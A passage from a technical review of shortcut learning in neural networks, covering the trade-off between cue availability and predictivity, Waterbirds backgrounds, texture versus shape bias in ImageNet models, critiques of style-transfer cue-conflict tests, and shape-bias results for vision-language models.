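A second experiment tested whether a network would rely on an easy cue over a more predictive hard one. The inputs were strings of 32 binary digits. The first 16 carried the easy cue, which a single linear layer can extract. The other 16 carried the hard cue, which depends on a combination of digits (an exclusive-or, or parity, rule), so no single digit is informative. The hard cue agreed with the label 90% of the time, and the researchers varied the easy cue's agreement from 50% to 100%. They trained a five-layer network on 256 examples, then tested its use of each cue on data in which the other was uninformative.

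When the easy cue was a poor predictor, the network relied on the hard one. But at a predictivity of 0.8, it already relied more on the easy cue, although the hard cue alone would have been right more often. Probes could reliably recover the hard cue only from networks that used it, but they could recover the easy cue fairly well even when it was useless. The training set was very small for this task, since 16 binary digits have 65,536 possible patterns. In later experiments, the amount of data mattered a great deal.

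### Measuring bias against an optimal classifier

Two imperfect cues together can be more accurate than the better one alone, so using the weaker cue is not necessarily a mistake. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, therefore compared networks with the best possible classifier for the same data. They generated each example in three steps.

First, they drew a label *y*, either +1 or −1. Next, they drew two hidden values, *z<sub>s</sub>* for the potential shortcut and *z<sub>c</sub>* for the core cue, from bell curves with variance 1 centred on *yμ<sub>s</sub>* and *yμ<sub>c</sub>*. The distance *μ* fixes a cue's predictivity *ρ*, which is the probability that the hidden value has the same sign as the label:

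*ρ* = Φ(*μ*)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so *μ* = 1.28 gives a predictivity of 0.90. Finally, they turned the hidden values into an input of 100 numbers:

*x* = *α<sub>s</sub>w<sub>s</sub>z<sub>s</sub>* + *α<sub>c</sub>w<sub>c</sub>z<sub>c</sub>*

The vectors *w<sub>s</sub>* and *w<sub>c</sub>* are random directions of length 1. The factors *α<sub>s</sub>* and *α<sub>c</sub>* set how available each cue is, because a cue with a larger factor accounts for more of the variation in the input. In a separate experiment, the researchers made a cue less available by passing it through layers of a random network.

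They trained each network on 3,200 examples, then tested it on a grid of 900 combinations of *z<sub>s</sub>* and *z<sub>c</sub>*. The network's *reliance* on the shortcut is the agreement of its answers with the sign of *z<sub>s</sub>*, minus their agreement with the sign of *z<sub>c</sub>*, on a scale from −1 to +1. Its *shortcut bias* is this reliance minus that of the optimal classifier.

In the main experiments, the hidden values had a correlation of 0.6 within each class, so the optimal classifier's weights are proportional to *μ<sub>s</sub>* − 0.6*μ<sub>c</sub>* for the spurious cue and *μ<sub>c</sub>* − 0.6*μ<sub>s</sub>* for the core cue. For predictivities of 0.85 and 0.90 these are 0.27 and 0.66, so the core cue should count about two and a half times as much. The availabilities do not appear in these weights, because an optimal classifier can undo any scaling of its inputs. If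 changing *α<sub>s</sub>* or *α<sub>c</sub>* alters how much a network relies on each cue, the cues' statistics alone cannot explain the change.

When both cues had a predictivity of 0.90, the networks favoured the more available one. If that cue was amplified enough, they favoured it even when it was the poorer predictor. The bias grew with depth in networks trained on a shortcut that had a predictivity of 0.85 and was 64 times as available as the core cue. Networks with ReLU hidden units, which pass on positive inputs and output zero for negative ones, had a larger bias than otherwise identical linear networks. A single nonlinear hidden layer was enough to produce the bias.

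The researchers found the same pattern in simple images of a circle and a square whose colours carried the two hidden values. A ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, favoured whichever object covered more pixels. When the circle was four times as large as the square, the network favoured the circle even if the circle predicted the label less well than the square did. Size may help explain why networks learn to use backgrounds and textures, which often fill much of a photograph.

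### The theorem and a worked case

The same paper derives the trade-off for a very wide network with one hidden layer. Training such a network is approximately equivalent to regression with a fixed measure of similarity between inputs, called the neural tangent kernel. To measure the network's sensitivity to cue *i*, written *ζ<sub>i</sub>*, the researchers rescaled only that cue and calculated how much the pattern of the network's predictions changed. They define *ζ<sub>i</sub>* as a derivative with respect to the rescaling.

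In a linear network, rescaling either cue only multiplies all the predictions by a constant. Their pattern stays the same, so the two sensitivities are equal whatever the availabilities *a*<sub>1</sub> and *a*<sub>2</sub>. In a ReLU network, the first eight derivatives are equal for the two cues, but the ninth differs:

|*ζ*<sub>1</sub>| − |*ζ*<sub>2</sub>| = *C*(*a*<sub>1</sub>²*μ*<sub>1</sub>² − *a*<sub>2</sub>²*μ*<sub>2</sub>²)

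*C* = 5670(*a*<sub>1</sub>*a*<sub>2</sub>*μ*<sub>1</sub>*μ*<sub>2</sub>)<sup>8</sup> / (*a*<sub>1</sub>²*μ*<sub>1</sub>² + *a*<sub>2</sub>²*μ*<sub>2</sub>²)<sup>9</sup>

Since *C* is positive, the network is more sensitive to the cue with the larger product *aμ*. Availability can therefore compensate for poor predictivity.

Suppose the first cue has an availability of 2 and a predictivity of 0.79, and the second an availability of 1 and a predictivity of 0.90. Converting the predictivities gives *μ*<sub>1</sub> = 0.806 and *μ*<sub>2</sub> = 1.282. The products are 2 × 0.806 = 1.61 and 1 × 1.282 = 1.28, so the bias is towards the first cue, even though it is the weaker predictor. If the availabilities were equal, the bias would be towards the second. A cue with twice the availability is favoured over one with a predictivity of 0.90 as long as its own *μ* is above 0.641, which is a predictivity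 of about 0.74.

These thresholds are only illustrative. A difference that first appears in the ninth derivative has almost no effect when the rescaling is small, so the theorem gives the direction of the bias but barely constrains its size. The proof also assumes that the examples of each class lie very close to their centre. With so little scatter, both cues would predict the label almost perfectly, whereas the conversion between *μ* and *ρ* above assumes a variance of 1.

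Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, criticise this assumption because real data are scattered. They studied linear networks trained on clusters of examples, where the shortcut holds in the large clusters and fails in the small ones. If the cluster centres are at right angles to one another, the size of the weight on a cluster's direction is

*πm* / (*v* + *πm*²)

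where *π* is the cluster's share of the data, *m* is the distance of its centre from the origin and *v* is the average variance within clusters. Take a cluster with 47.5% of the data and another with 2.5%, both with *m* = 2. At *v* = 1 the weights are 0.33 and 0.045, so the large cluster counts about seven times as much. At *v* = 0.01 they are 0.50 and 0.45, and the imbalance almost disappears. An analysis that assumes tiny variances would miss this effect. It occurs even in the best linear fit to the data, so it is a different problem from Hermann and Mobahi's shortcut bias, which counts only reliance beyond the optimum.

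### Birds and backgrounds

Waterbirds is a dataset of photographed birds pasted onto photographs of land or water. The task is to tell water birds from land birds, and the usual training set shows most birds against a matching background. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on versions in which the bird's predictivity was 0.99 and the background's varied. They then tested the networks on birds against matching and conflicting backgrounds.

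As the background became more predictive, accuracy rose on the matching pairs and fell on the conflicting ones. The gap grew much faster than it would for an optimal classifier, which suggests that the background was more available than the bird. To test this, the researchers made the background less available by covering parts of it, removing its colour, blurring it or adding noise. The networks then relied more on the bird. Enlarging the bird had the same effect, but this changes the availability of both cues at once.

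Accuracy alone would be weaker evidence that a network relies on the background, because *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) points out that accuracy on background tests can also fall when a network confuses similar classes. Changing the background directly and comparing the result with an optimal classifier makes that explanation less likely for Waterbirds.

### Why ImageNet favours texture

When shape and texture each predicted the label perfectly in the Trifeature dataset, AlexNet and ResNet-50 learned shape rather than texture. But after training on ImageNet, the same architectures usually classify by texture when the two cues indicate different classes. Since the architectures are the same, the difference must come from the images or the training.

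Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) reached a similar conclusion earlier in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*. They trained both networks from scratch on images with conflicting shapes and textures, labelled by either shape or texture. In one set, each image showed a large letter made of small copies of another letter. Both networks learned to identify the large letter at least as accurately as the small one, and AlexNet learned it with less data and in less time.

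They then examined the standard way of preparing pictures for ImageNet training, which cuts out a random rectangle covering between 8% and 100% of the picture and enlarges it. A small piece of a cat is likely to show fur but not the whole outline, so cropping makes global shape a less reliable cue. The researchers measured shape preference as the share of shape answers among all answers that matched either the shape or the texture. When they always took the centre of the picture instead of a random rectangle, ResNet-50's shape preference rose from 19.5% to 28.4%. Distorting colours, blurring pictures and adding noise also raised this share. The table shows the effects of adding the changes one after another.

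| Training of ResNet-50 | Shape preference | Answers matching shape | Answers matching texture | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard random crops | 19.5% | 11.7% | 48.4% | 76.6% |
| + colour distortion | 25.8% | 15.3% | 44.2% | 76.9% |
| + blur | 30.7% | 17.2% | 38.8% | 76.8% |
| + noise | 36.1% | 20.1% | 35.5% | 75.9% |
| + crops of at least 64% | 48.7% | 29.1% | 30.7% | 73.5% |
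| + stronger alterations | 55.2% | 33.3% | 27.1% | 72.0% |
| + longer training | 62.2% | 38.3% | 23.3% | 71.1% |

The final network followed shape more often than texture, but on almost 40% of the images its answer matched neither. Discouraging the use of texture also lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs by 5.5 points, because texture is useful on ImageNet.

The architecture and the training objective mattered less. A network that used attention, the mechanism in transformers, instead of convolution had a shape preference of 20.2%, compared with 23.2% for a comparable CNN. A network trained without labels, by matching altered copies of the same picture, reached 37.0%, but one trained with labels on pictures altered in the same way reached 40.4%.

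The networks still represented shape, even though they based their decisions on texture. On the conflict images, probes on AlexNet's last convolutional layer identified the shape with 77.9% accuracy and the texture with 65.6%. Probes on ResNet-50, just before its final averaging step, identified the shape with 66.2% accuracy and the texture with 80.9%. Chance was 6.25%. Shape was harder to decode from the layers after these, so part of the preference for texture may arise late in the network.

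Several differences between the datasets could explain the opposite results. Trifeature shows each shape whole, with only small rotations, and either cue is enough to identify the class. An animal's outline in ImageNet changes with its pose, and random cropping often removes part of it. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith also suggest that ImageNet's labels favour texture, since they include many dog breeds with similar shapes. The cropping experiment directly supports only the cropping explanation, and its effect was too small to account for the whole texture preference.

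### The amount of data and the order of learning

*Simplicity bias* is the tendency of networks to learn simple rules before, or instead of, complex ones. Shah and colleagues demonstrated it in 2020 with examples that each joined a handwritten digit to a photograph of a vehicle. A 0 always came with a car and a 1 with a truck, so either half gave the answer. The trained networks' predictions depended entirely on the digit, and replacing the photograph did not change them. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) revisits the task and finds, using the top-ranked components in a spectral analysis, that networks generally learn the photograph too, so a cue can affect what a network learns without determining its predictions.

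A cue's simplicity is harder to define. *Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) lists several competing definitions, including the number of straight pieces in the decision boundary, the number of parameters needed, and decodability before training. If "simple" means "learned first", the theory predicts nothing. Paren therefore used parity rules, whose difficulty an experimenter can set in advance. The label depends on whether a hidden subset of a string's digits contains an odd number of ones, and the subset is harder to find in longer strings.

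With at least 80,000 training examples, both transformers and simpler fully connected networks always learned to use the more predictive of two such cues. This limits how far Hermann and Lampinen's result with 256 examples can be generalized. More data did not always help, however. In another experiment, five easy cues were each right 60% of the time, and one harder cue was always right. With 8,000 examples, both kinds of network failed to use the perfect cue once its string was long enough. With an unlimited supply of new examples, the fully connected networks improved, while the transformers often did worse within the fixed training time. In general, the transformers did better than the fully connected networks with unreliable cues and worse with hard ones, but they also had about 35 times as many parameters and different training settings.

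*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) offers a theory of when a network should switch cues. It treats learning as compression, which favors the rule with the smallest total of bits needed to describe it and bits needed to correct its predictions on *N* examples. Suppose an easy rule takes 100 bits to describe and 0.5 bits per example to correct, and a hard rule takes 1,000 and 0.2. At 1,000 examples the totals are 600 and 1,200 bits, so the theory favors the easy rule. The totals are equal at 3,000 examples, and beyond that the theory favors the hard rule.

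The researchers tested the theory on handwritten digits with two extra cues, the digit's colour and a small watermark. As the training set grew, networks switched from colour to the digit's shape. In a second setting, they switched from shape to the watermark, which predicted the label better but required the network to memorise many patterns. More data can thus remove one shortcut and introduce another. Across all settings, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. The predictions were not fully independent of the networks' behaviour, because the researchers estimated each rule's description length from how quickly a network learned that cue in isolation. The theory also treats the cues as separate alternatives, but the networks switched gradually and used both cues near the switching point.

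The cue a language model relies on can also change during training. In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked models questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. Larger countries tend to appear more often in text, so a model could often answer correctly by choosing the more frequent name. The models' choices first followed the frequency of the names, then their position in the question, and finally the correct answer. The researchers saw the same order in OLMo-2, a family of openly documented language models with up to 32 billion parameters, although the models with 1 and 7 billion parameters never got beyond using position on the country question.

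To distinguish reliance on frequency from partial knowledge, Chan and colleagues also asked which item was smaller, where the more frequent name is usually the wrong answer. At the earliest available stage of the 32-billion-parameter model, frequency still best explained its choices in eight of nine such tasks. When they trained small models on data in which all countries were about equally common, the frequency phase was weaker and the models learned the correct rule faster. This is evidence that the statistics of the training text cause the early preference, though the intervention was tested only in small models.

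Later training can override a network's early preference for one cue. In *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) laid artificial textures over small photographs of objects in ten categories. Networks that saw the texture match the object only 10% of the time during early training followed the texture on 6.8% of images where the two conflicted, compared with 74.7% for networks that saw them match 75% of the time. The researchers then trained both groups on images in which the texture reliably indicated the object's category. After one pass through these data, the 10% group followed texture on 82.7% of conflicting images, and after 48 passes every network did so on all of them.

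People show a simplicity bias too. In *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks* (2026), 207 people learned to sort pictures of bugs by one body part, with two exceptions to the rule. Small networks given the same sequences of trials also showed the bias.

### From two cues to large pretrained models

The theory of two bell-curve cues describes a network that starts with random connections and learns one task. A pretrained model starts with features from earlier training, which change the cues available to it. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues tested this by fitting only a new final layer to a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. The model still responded to changes in the Waterbirds background, but pretraining reduced this sensitivity. Burgert and colleagues found that networks trained from scratch were more sensitive to the loss of colour and texture than pretrained networks fine-tuned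 on the same data. According to *Representation biases* (2025), pretraining on a hard feature can also narrow the gap between how strongly a network represents hard and easy features.

Lim and colleagues adapted the idea of availability to a pretrained ResNet-18 by measuring how closely a set of labels matched the patterns that the network learns fastest. On Waterbirds and on CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, the shortcut labels scored higher than the true ones. But the researchers had chosen the shortcut labels by inspecting the network's predictions, so some agreement was to be expected. They also warn that the measure might miss some shortcut labels when a stronger shortcut dominates the true label. The trade-off may still apply after pretraining, but pretraining changes which cues are available, so researchers have to measure availability in the pretrained network itself.

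Park and colleagues found that training a linear classifier on fixed features can create a shortcut. They used features from several frozen image models, including the large pretrained models DINOv2 and OpenCLIP. Averaged over the models, accuracy on conflict images was 56.9% when the added texture was uninformative in the training data, but 11.4% when it predicted the label perfectly.

Many large models receive no such final training. A vision-language model learns to match pictures with text and can classify a photograph by comparing it with descriptions of the possible labels. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) notes that tests such as Waterbirds show what a model learns from a deliberately skewed training set, whereas vision-language models learn from broader data with no single target label. Nobody has set the predictivity of shape, texture or background in those data, so the optimal classifier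 that Hermann and Mobahi use to define bias is unknown.

*Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) compared the behaviour of 194 vision-language models with up to 3.6 billion parameters. One test used composite pictures in which both the background and a nearby object could suggest the wrong type of car. Each model's score was its accuracy on the combination of car, background and object it handled worst. Model size had a rank correlation of 0.68 with ImageNet accuracy but only 0.05 with this score. Training set size had a correlation of 0.41 with the score, and models trained on carefully filtered data tended to do better.

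That pattern fits the idea that training data determine which cues a model uses, but it does not test the formula for *aμ*. The models differed in many ways at once, and the researchers did not measure how available or predictive the background was in the models' training data. When Sarridis and colleagues compared models that differed only in size, the larger model did better on the car test in 12 cases and worse in 13.

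## Cue-conflict tests

Natural photographs almost never show a cat's shape with an elephant's texture, so researchers have to make such pictures to measure cue preference. Most later studies use the set that Geirhos and colleagues made for *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, or a variant of it. Much of the dispute about their result concerns how they made the pictures and scored the answers.

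### Why outlines were not enough

Geirhos and colleagues first tried showing each cue by itself. They took 160 colour photographs of objects on white backgrounds, ten in each of 16 everyday categories such as bear, bottle and truck, and made greyscale copies, black silhouettes and line drawings of the edges. They also collected 48 texture pictures, three per category. For animals these were mostly close-ups of skin or fur. Bottles have no distinctive surface, so their texture pictures showed many bottles crowded together.

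People and four CNNs named nearly all the photographs, greyscale copies and textures correctly. The CNNs were certain to succeed on the photographs and textures because the researchers had kept only pictures that all four could name. The CNNs did much worse than people on silhouettes, and the gap was even wider on line drawings. This could be because CNNs need texture, but domain shift could also explain it. The researchers therefore wanted pictures that kept more of a photograph's statistics but had conflicting shape and texture cues.

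### How style transfer combines two objects

They made them with style transfer, a method that Leon Gatys and colleagues published in 2016. It uses a trained CNN to separate a picture's layout from its surface. Each filter *i* in a layer of the CNN produces a response *F<sub>i</sub>*(*x*) at every position *x*. The responses themselves describe the layout, because they record what is where. The surface description is a table of sums called the Gram matrix:

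*G<sub>ij</sub>* = Σ<sub>*x*</sub> *F<sub>i</sub>*(*x*) *F<sub>j</sub>*(*x*)

Each entry in a Gram matrix records how strongly two filters respond together, summed over the whole image. Rearranging the positions would not change any entry, so the matrix keeps the statistics of a surface but not its arrangement. The style-transfer algorithm puts elephant skin on a cat by adjusting the pixels of a new image until its filter responses resemble those of the cat photograph and its Gram matrices resemble those of the skin.

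The sum runs over the whole picture, so the skin covers the background as well as the cat. "Texture" here means whatever the Gram matrices of one particular CNN capture, which may not be what a person would call texture.

In the researchers' example, ResNet-50 gave "Indian elephant" a probability of 81% for the skin alone and "tabby cat" 71% for the photograph. For the combined image, it gave "Indian elephant" 64%, and none of its top three answers was a cat. The full set pairs each of the 16 shape categories with each of the 16 texture categories five times, for a total of 1,280 images. The analysis excludes the 80 images in which both cues come from the same category.

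### The procedure and the score

Ten people classified the images. Each image appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a burst of visual noise intended to limit feedback processing in the brain, since the CNNs have no feedback. The participants then had 1.5 seconds to click one of 16 icons. Their instructions were to choose the category they saw, and that no answer was right or wrong. For the CNNs, the researchers combined the probabilities of the relevant ImageNet labels into the same 16 categories. The score, usually called *shape bias*, is the measure of shape preference that Hermann, Chen and Kornblith later used in their cropping experiments:

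shape bias = *N*<sub>shape</sub> / (*N*<sub>shape</sub> + *N*<sub>texture</sub>)

where *N* counts the answers that match each cue. Answers that match neither drop out.

People had a shape bias of 95.9%, compared with 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. A deeper ResNet trained on Open Images, a different photograph collection, had a similar preference for texture, so the result is not specific to ImageNet.

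ResNet-50's score means that, on mixtures of this kind, 78% of its answers that matched either cue matched the texture. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith could still decode the shape from the network's activity on about two thirds of conflict images using probes, so the score does not show that it lacks shape features. The score also does not measure how much the network relies on each cue. Burgert and colleagues studied reliance by removing cues instead of setting them against each other, and reached a different answer.

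### Training on pictures with the wrong texture

If networks learn texture because it is enough to solve ImageNet, they should learn something else once texture stops predicting the label. Geirhos and colleagues tested this with Stylized-ImageNet, a version of ImageNet in which each picture keeps its label but takes on the style of a painting chosen at random from a collection of 79,434. A lemur, for example, still has roughly a lemur's shape but no longer has fur. They made the dataset with a different, faster style-transfer method from the one used for the test images, so a network could not do well on the test merely by getting used to one algorithm's artefacts.

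The repainting removed most of the useful local information. BagNet-9 had a top-5 accuracy of 70.0% on ImageNet but only 10.0% on Stylized-ImageNet, even after training on it. An unrestricted ResNet-50 trained on Stylized-ImageNet reached 79.0% on it. On the conflict images, this ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 81%, compared with 22% for the standard one, so the preference for texture is not built into the architecture. The retrained network had started from weights learned on ordinary ImageNet, so the new data reversed an existing preference.

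The researchers also argued that shape-based features make a network more robust. In their own tests, the retrained network did handle most distortions better than the standard network, including noise and changes of contrast. But on a broader benchmark of 15 kinds of image corruption, its error score was 77.3, slightly worse than the standard network's 76.7. A network trained on both versions of ImageNet scored 69.3. The large rise in shape bias therefore barely changed average robustness on that benchmark, and the improvement came from mixing the training data.

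### Shape inside the texture

If a network answers "bottle" when it sees a truck covered in bottles, the test counts this as a texture response, but the network may have recognised the shape of a bottle from the many bottle outlines in the texture. Burgert and colleagues raise this objection, along with the related one that the texture picture's colours are carried over too. Geirhos and colleagues had already accepted part of the first objection, since their definition of texture allows for repeated local shapes.

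Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, looked for evidence of the mixing of shape and texture in networks' results for each category. If style transfer preserved shape faithfully, networks should recognise the shapes of the same categories in conflict images, silhouettes and edge drawings. Shape accuracy on the conflict images correlated mainly with accuracy on edge drawings and hardly with accuracy on silhouettes, which suggests that the transferred "shape" is mostly local contour. Accuracy on the texture labels also correlated with accuracy on pure shapes, although a clean texture cue should have nothing to do with shape. This second correlation is weaker evidence, because some categories may be easier to recognise in any form.

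Even with this objection, people and CNNs still differ. But "local information" describes what the CNNs favour in these images better than "texture" does, because it includes small shapes and colour.

### Texture in the background

In a conflict image of a cat with elephant skin, the skin texture covers the entire picture, but the cat's outline appears only once. A CNN that adds up local evidence over all positions will therefore collect far more evidence for the elephant. Tartaglini, Vong and Lake (2022) tested how much this matters in *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines* by fading only the texture outside the object to white in six steps.

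They also replaced the classification task with one modelled on experiments with children. In those experiments, a child sees an unfamiliar object, hears a made-up name for it, and chooses whether an object with the same shape or one with the same texture has the same name. To test a network, the researchers fed it the three images separately, recorded the activity just before the output layer, and checked which candidate produced activity more similar to the first image's. One candidate is always more similar, so every trial gives a shape or texture choice, and chance is 50%.

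With the full background, the standard ResNet-50 chose the shape on 2% of trials, compared with about 20% in the classification task on the same images. Every model chose the shape more often as the background faded. With a white background, ResNet-50 was slightly above chance, and the vision transformers chose the shape on 70–80% of trials. A ResNet-50 trained without labels, using a method called DINO, came close to 100%. The researchers found a very similar pattern when they repeated the experiment with the original classification procedure, so the change of task does not explain the effect.

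The shape match lay exactly on top of the original object, which may have inflated the preference for shape. Even a ResNet-50 with random connections preferred the shape, which suggests that the overlap had some influence. When Tartaglini and colleagues moved the objects to random positions, the models' shape choices varied more but stayed above chance. With 16 new shapes and 16 new textures that belonged to no familiar category, the models chose shape less often overall, and some preferred texture when the objects were largest.

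A white background removes texture, but it also gives the object a sharp edge against an empty surround, which makes the outline easier to find. The experiment shows that the measured preference depends heavily on the background, but it does not separate the effect of weaker texture from that of clearer shape. The result also conflicts with a control by Geirhos and colleagues, who filled silhouettes with texture on a white background and still found a preference for texture in CNNs, though a smaller one. Tartaglini and colleagues attribute the difference to what lies inside the outline. Filling a silhouette erases the eyes, legs and other inner contours of the animal that supplies the shape, and may add recognisable parts of the animal that supplies the texture. Their own images kept the inner contours that style transfer had preserved.

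The background cannot account for the whole difference between networks and people, because people saw the same texture-covered images and chose the shape almost every time. Tartaglini and colleagues suggest that networks have more trouble than people separating an object from a busy background. If so, the conflict test partly measures that skill.

### Why people chose the shape

The other suggestion is that the response screen steered people toward shape. Each button showed an icon of its category, and an icon is essentially a small silhouette. A participant who noticed both a cat's outline and elephant skin might have clicked the cat because the icon resembled the outline. Burgert and colleagues make the same criticism, and used buttons with words in their own experiment.

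The original controls do not settle this, because they used the same icons. When Geirhos and colleagues told another ten people to ignore the shape and click on the texture, they still mostly chose the shape. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues, 2024) puts the participants' shape bias at about 70%. That could mean that people find shape hard to ignore, that the icons biased them towards it, or that the textures were hard to identify.

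Studies without icons make it unlikely that the screen created the preference. Since 1988, developmental psychologists have found, often in studies with real objects, that young children apply a new name to objects of the same shape. In *Would you still call this Dax?*, Tür, Kamath and colleagues (2026) showed 30 adults pairs of pictures, gave the object in the first picture a made-up name, and asked them to rate from 1 to 7 whether both objects could have that name. Changes of shape lowered the ratings more than changes of texture did. Extending a new name is a different task from recognising a familiar animal in a fifth of a second, so the icons may still have inflated the 95.9% figure.

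The third possibility, that the textures were hard to identify, has direct support. Kim and colleagues asked 22 people to name both the shape and the texture in conflict images. They got 78% of the shapes right but only 42% of the textures. They also agreed more about shape (0.73) than texture (0.29), on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. In one image, the elephant-skin texture nearly hides the keyboard's shape, and in others the texture is unrecognisable.

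We can roughly estimate how large this effect could be by imagining a viewer with no preference, who names whichever cue is recognisable and picks at random when both are. If recognising one cue is independent of recognising the other, this viewer recognises only the shape in 0.78 × 0.58 = 45% of images, only the texture in 0.22 × 0.42 = 9%, and both in 33%. Splitting the last group evenly gives about 62% shape answers and 26% texture answers, which is a shape bias of 71%. Unequal visibility could therefore raise a neutral viewer's shape bias from 50% to about 71%, and the remaining gap to 95.9% would need another explanation, such as a real preference.

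Gavrikov and colleagues defend the quality of the images by pointing out that at least one of the 19 models they tested answered correctly on all but 6 of the 1,200. But they counted an answer as correct if it matched either cue, so this result shows that at least one cue is nearly always recognisable, whereas a fair comparison between the cues requires both to be.

### What the ratio leaves out

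Shape bias is a ratio, so it doesn't measure how often a network recognises either cue. Kim and colleagues give the example of one network that matches the shape on 8% of images and the texture on 2%, and another that matches them on 80% and 20%. Both have a shape bias of 80%, although the first matches either cue on only 10% of images. The formula also returns a value for a network that cannot classify at all. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026), which compares several kinds of model on the same images, includes one whose classification layer still had random connections. That model's choices varied erratically from category to category. In the other models, the balance between shape and texture also differed a great deal between objects, and an average over 16 categories hides this variation.

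A rising ratio is ambiguous for the same reason, because it goes up whether a network gets better at shape or worse at texture. Gavrikov and colleagues raised one model's shape bias from 59% to 89.5% by adding random noise to the conflict images, because noise destroys fine texture before it destroys outlines. Cutting the images into small squares and shuffling the squares lowered the shape bias to 8.4%.

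Training can have the same effect as noise. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* describes a test in which the same 16 square patches form a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in another. A network gets credit only if it names both pictures, so ignoring texture cannot raise its score. Training on stylised images greatly increased shape bias but improved scores on this test little or not at all. Shape bias and scores on this test had a correlation of 0.64 across 86 models, so each accounts for about 41% of the variance in the other. The rise in shape bias from 22% to 81% after training on Stylized-ImageNet is good evidence that the network stopped following texture, but much weaker evidence that it learned to use an object's overall arrangement.

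The score also depends on which answers the network may give. ImageNet networks choose from 1,000 labels, but the test considers only those that belong to the 16 categories. In an example from Kim and colleagues, a network's three best guesses are rabbit, cat and dog. If "rabbit" is not a permitted answer, the network gets credit for recognising a cat. Across a range of CNNs, restricting the labels raised the average share of answers that matched the shape from 4% to 20%, and the share that matched the texture from 21% to 30%. Applying the formula to these averages gives a shape bias of 16% with all labels and 40% with the restricted ones, so the restriction distorts the result by making the CNNs' preference for texture look weaker.

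### Showing one cue per image

Kim and colleagues propose replacing the test with REFINED-BIAS, which is meant to avoid all these problems at once. It contains 6,000 images from 20 categories, and each image has either a shape cue or a texture cue, but not both. People judge ten of the categories, such as hourglass and clock, to be distinguished by shape, and the other ten, such as strawberry, cheetah and brain coral, by texture. To make a shape image, the researchers isolate the object, blur its interior and draw the remaining contours in white on black. To make a texture image, they cut patches from inside the object, away from its edges, and rearrange them.

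The score uses all 1,000 labels. Instead of asking only whether the first guess is right, it finds the rank *r* of the correct label in the network's list of guesses and averages the reciprocal over *N* images:

sensitivity = (1/*N*) Σ 1/*r*

A correct label contributes 1 if it ranks first, 0.5 if it ranks second and 0.01 if it ranks hundredth. The researchers report sensitivity to shape and to texture separately, so a network that recognises neither cue no longer looks like one that recognises both. They then calculate texture preference by dividing texture sensitivity by the sum of the two sensitivities.

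People find the new images much clearer. In a survey of 66 people, accuracy was 99% for shape and 87% for texture, and agreement was 0.98 and 0.80 respectively. A standard ResNet-50 has a texture preference of 0.49 on the new images, compared with 0.77 on the older ones. Kim and colleagues take this as a sign that the network does not depend strongly on texture, as Burgert and colleagues also concluded.

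Both figures can be correct, because REFINED-BIAS never puts the cues in conflict. The invented network that added a cat's outline signal to twice its surface signal would recognise every clear outline or surface shown alone. Its texture preference on the new measure would be 0.50, yet it would follow the surface in every conflict. Kim and colleagues maintain that their score is a more precise measure of preference. It is closer to a comparison of how well a network recognises each cue alone, which is useful but does not predict which cue the network will follow when they conflict.

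The choice of categories also limits the test. It measures shape on hourglasses and texture on strawberries, so the ratio would shift if one set of objects were easier than the other. The most interesting cases are animals such as cats, whose shape and texture are both informative. When the researchers tried categories in which neither cue dominates, the pattern they had used to validate the benchmark disappeared.

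That validation compared 32 differently trained versions of ResNet-50. The researchers expected four training strategies, including stylised images, to increase shape preference, and a fifth, adversarial training, to leave it unchanged. Adversarial training teaches a network to resist tiny, deliberately misleading changes to an image. REFINED-BIAS gave the expected result for all five. With the older images, two of the four expected increases were not significant, and adversarial training showed a large increase. With the ambiguous categories, only adversarial training had a significant effect (*p* = 0.006). Some groups contained only three networks, and the expectations are also questionable because stylised training barely improved performance on the anagrams.

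Domain shift is a problem here too, because white contours on black are close to the line drawings that Geirhos and colleagues had set aside. CNNs' first guesses were correct for 46% of the shape images and 63% of the texture images. This is far better than on the conflict images, but unfamiliarity could still lower the shape score. A training method that helps networks handle unfamiliar images in general could therefore raise that score without making them rely more on shape.

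### Vision-language models

Chatbots that accept pictures usually combine an image encoder with a language model. Many use the encoder from CLIP, a model that learned to match photographs with their captions. Gavrikov and colleagues gave the conflict images to a range of such systems and asked them either to describe each image briefly or to choose the best of the 16 categories. The table shows the multiple-choice results, along with results for people and for some models that only classify images.

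| System | Shape bias | Answers matching either cue |
|---|---|---|
| People | 96% | – |
| ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet | 22% | 67% |
| CLIP with a ResNet-50 encoder | 21% | 72% |
| CLIP with a large vision transformer | 60% | 84% |
| The same transformer, fine-tuned on ImageNet | 32% | 83% |
| GPT-4V | 48% | 70% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 59% | 83% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro Vision | 64% | 82% |
| InternVL-Chat 1.1 | 68% | 89% |
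| InstructBLIP Vicuna-7B | 74% | 72% |

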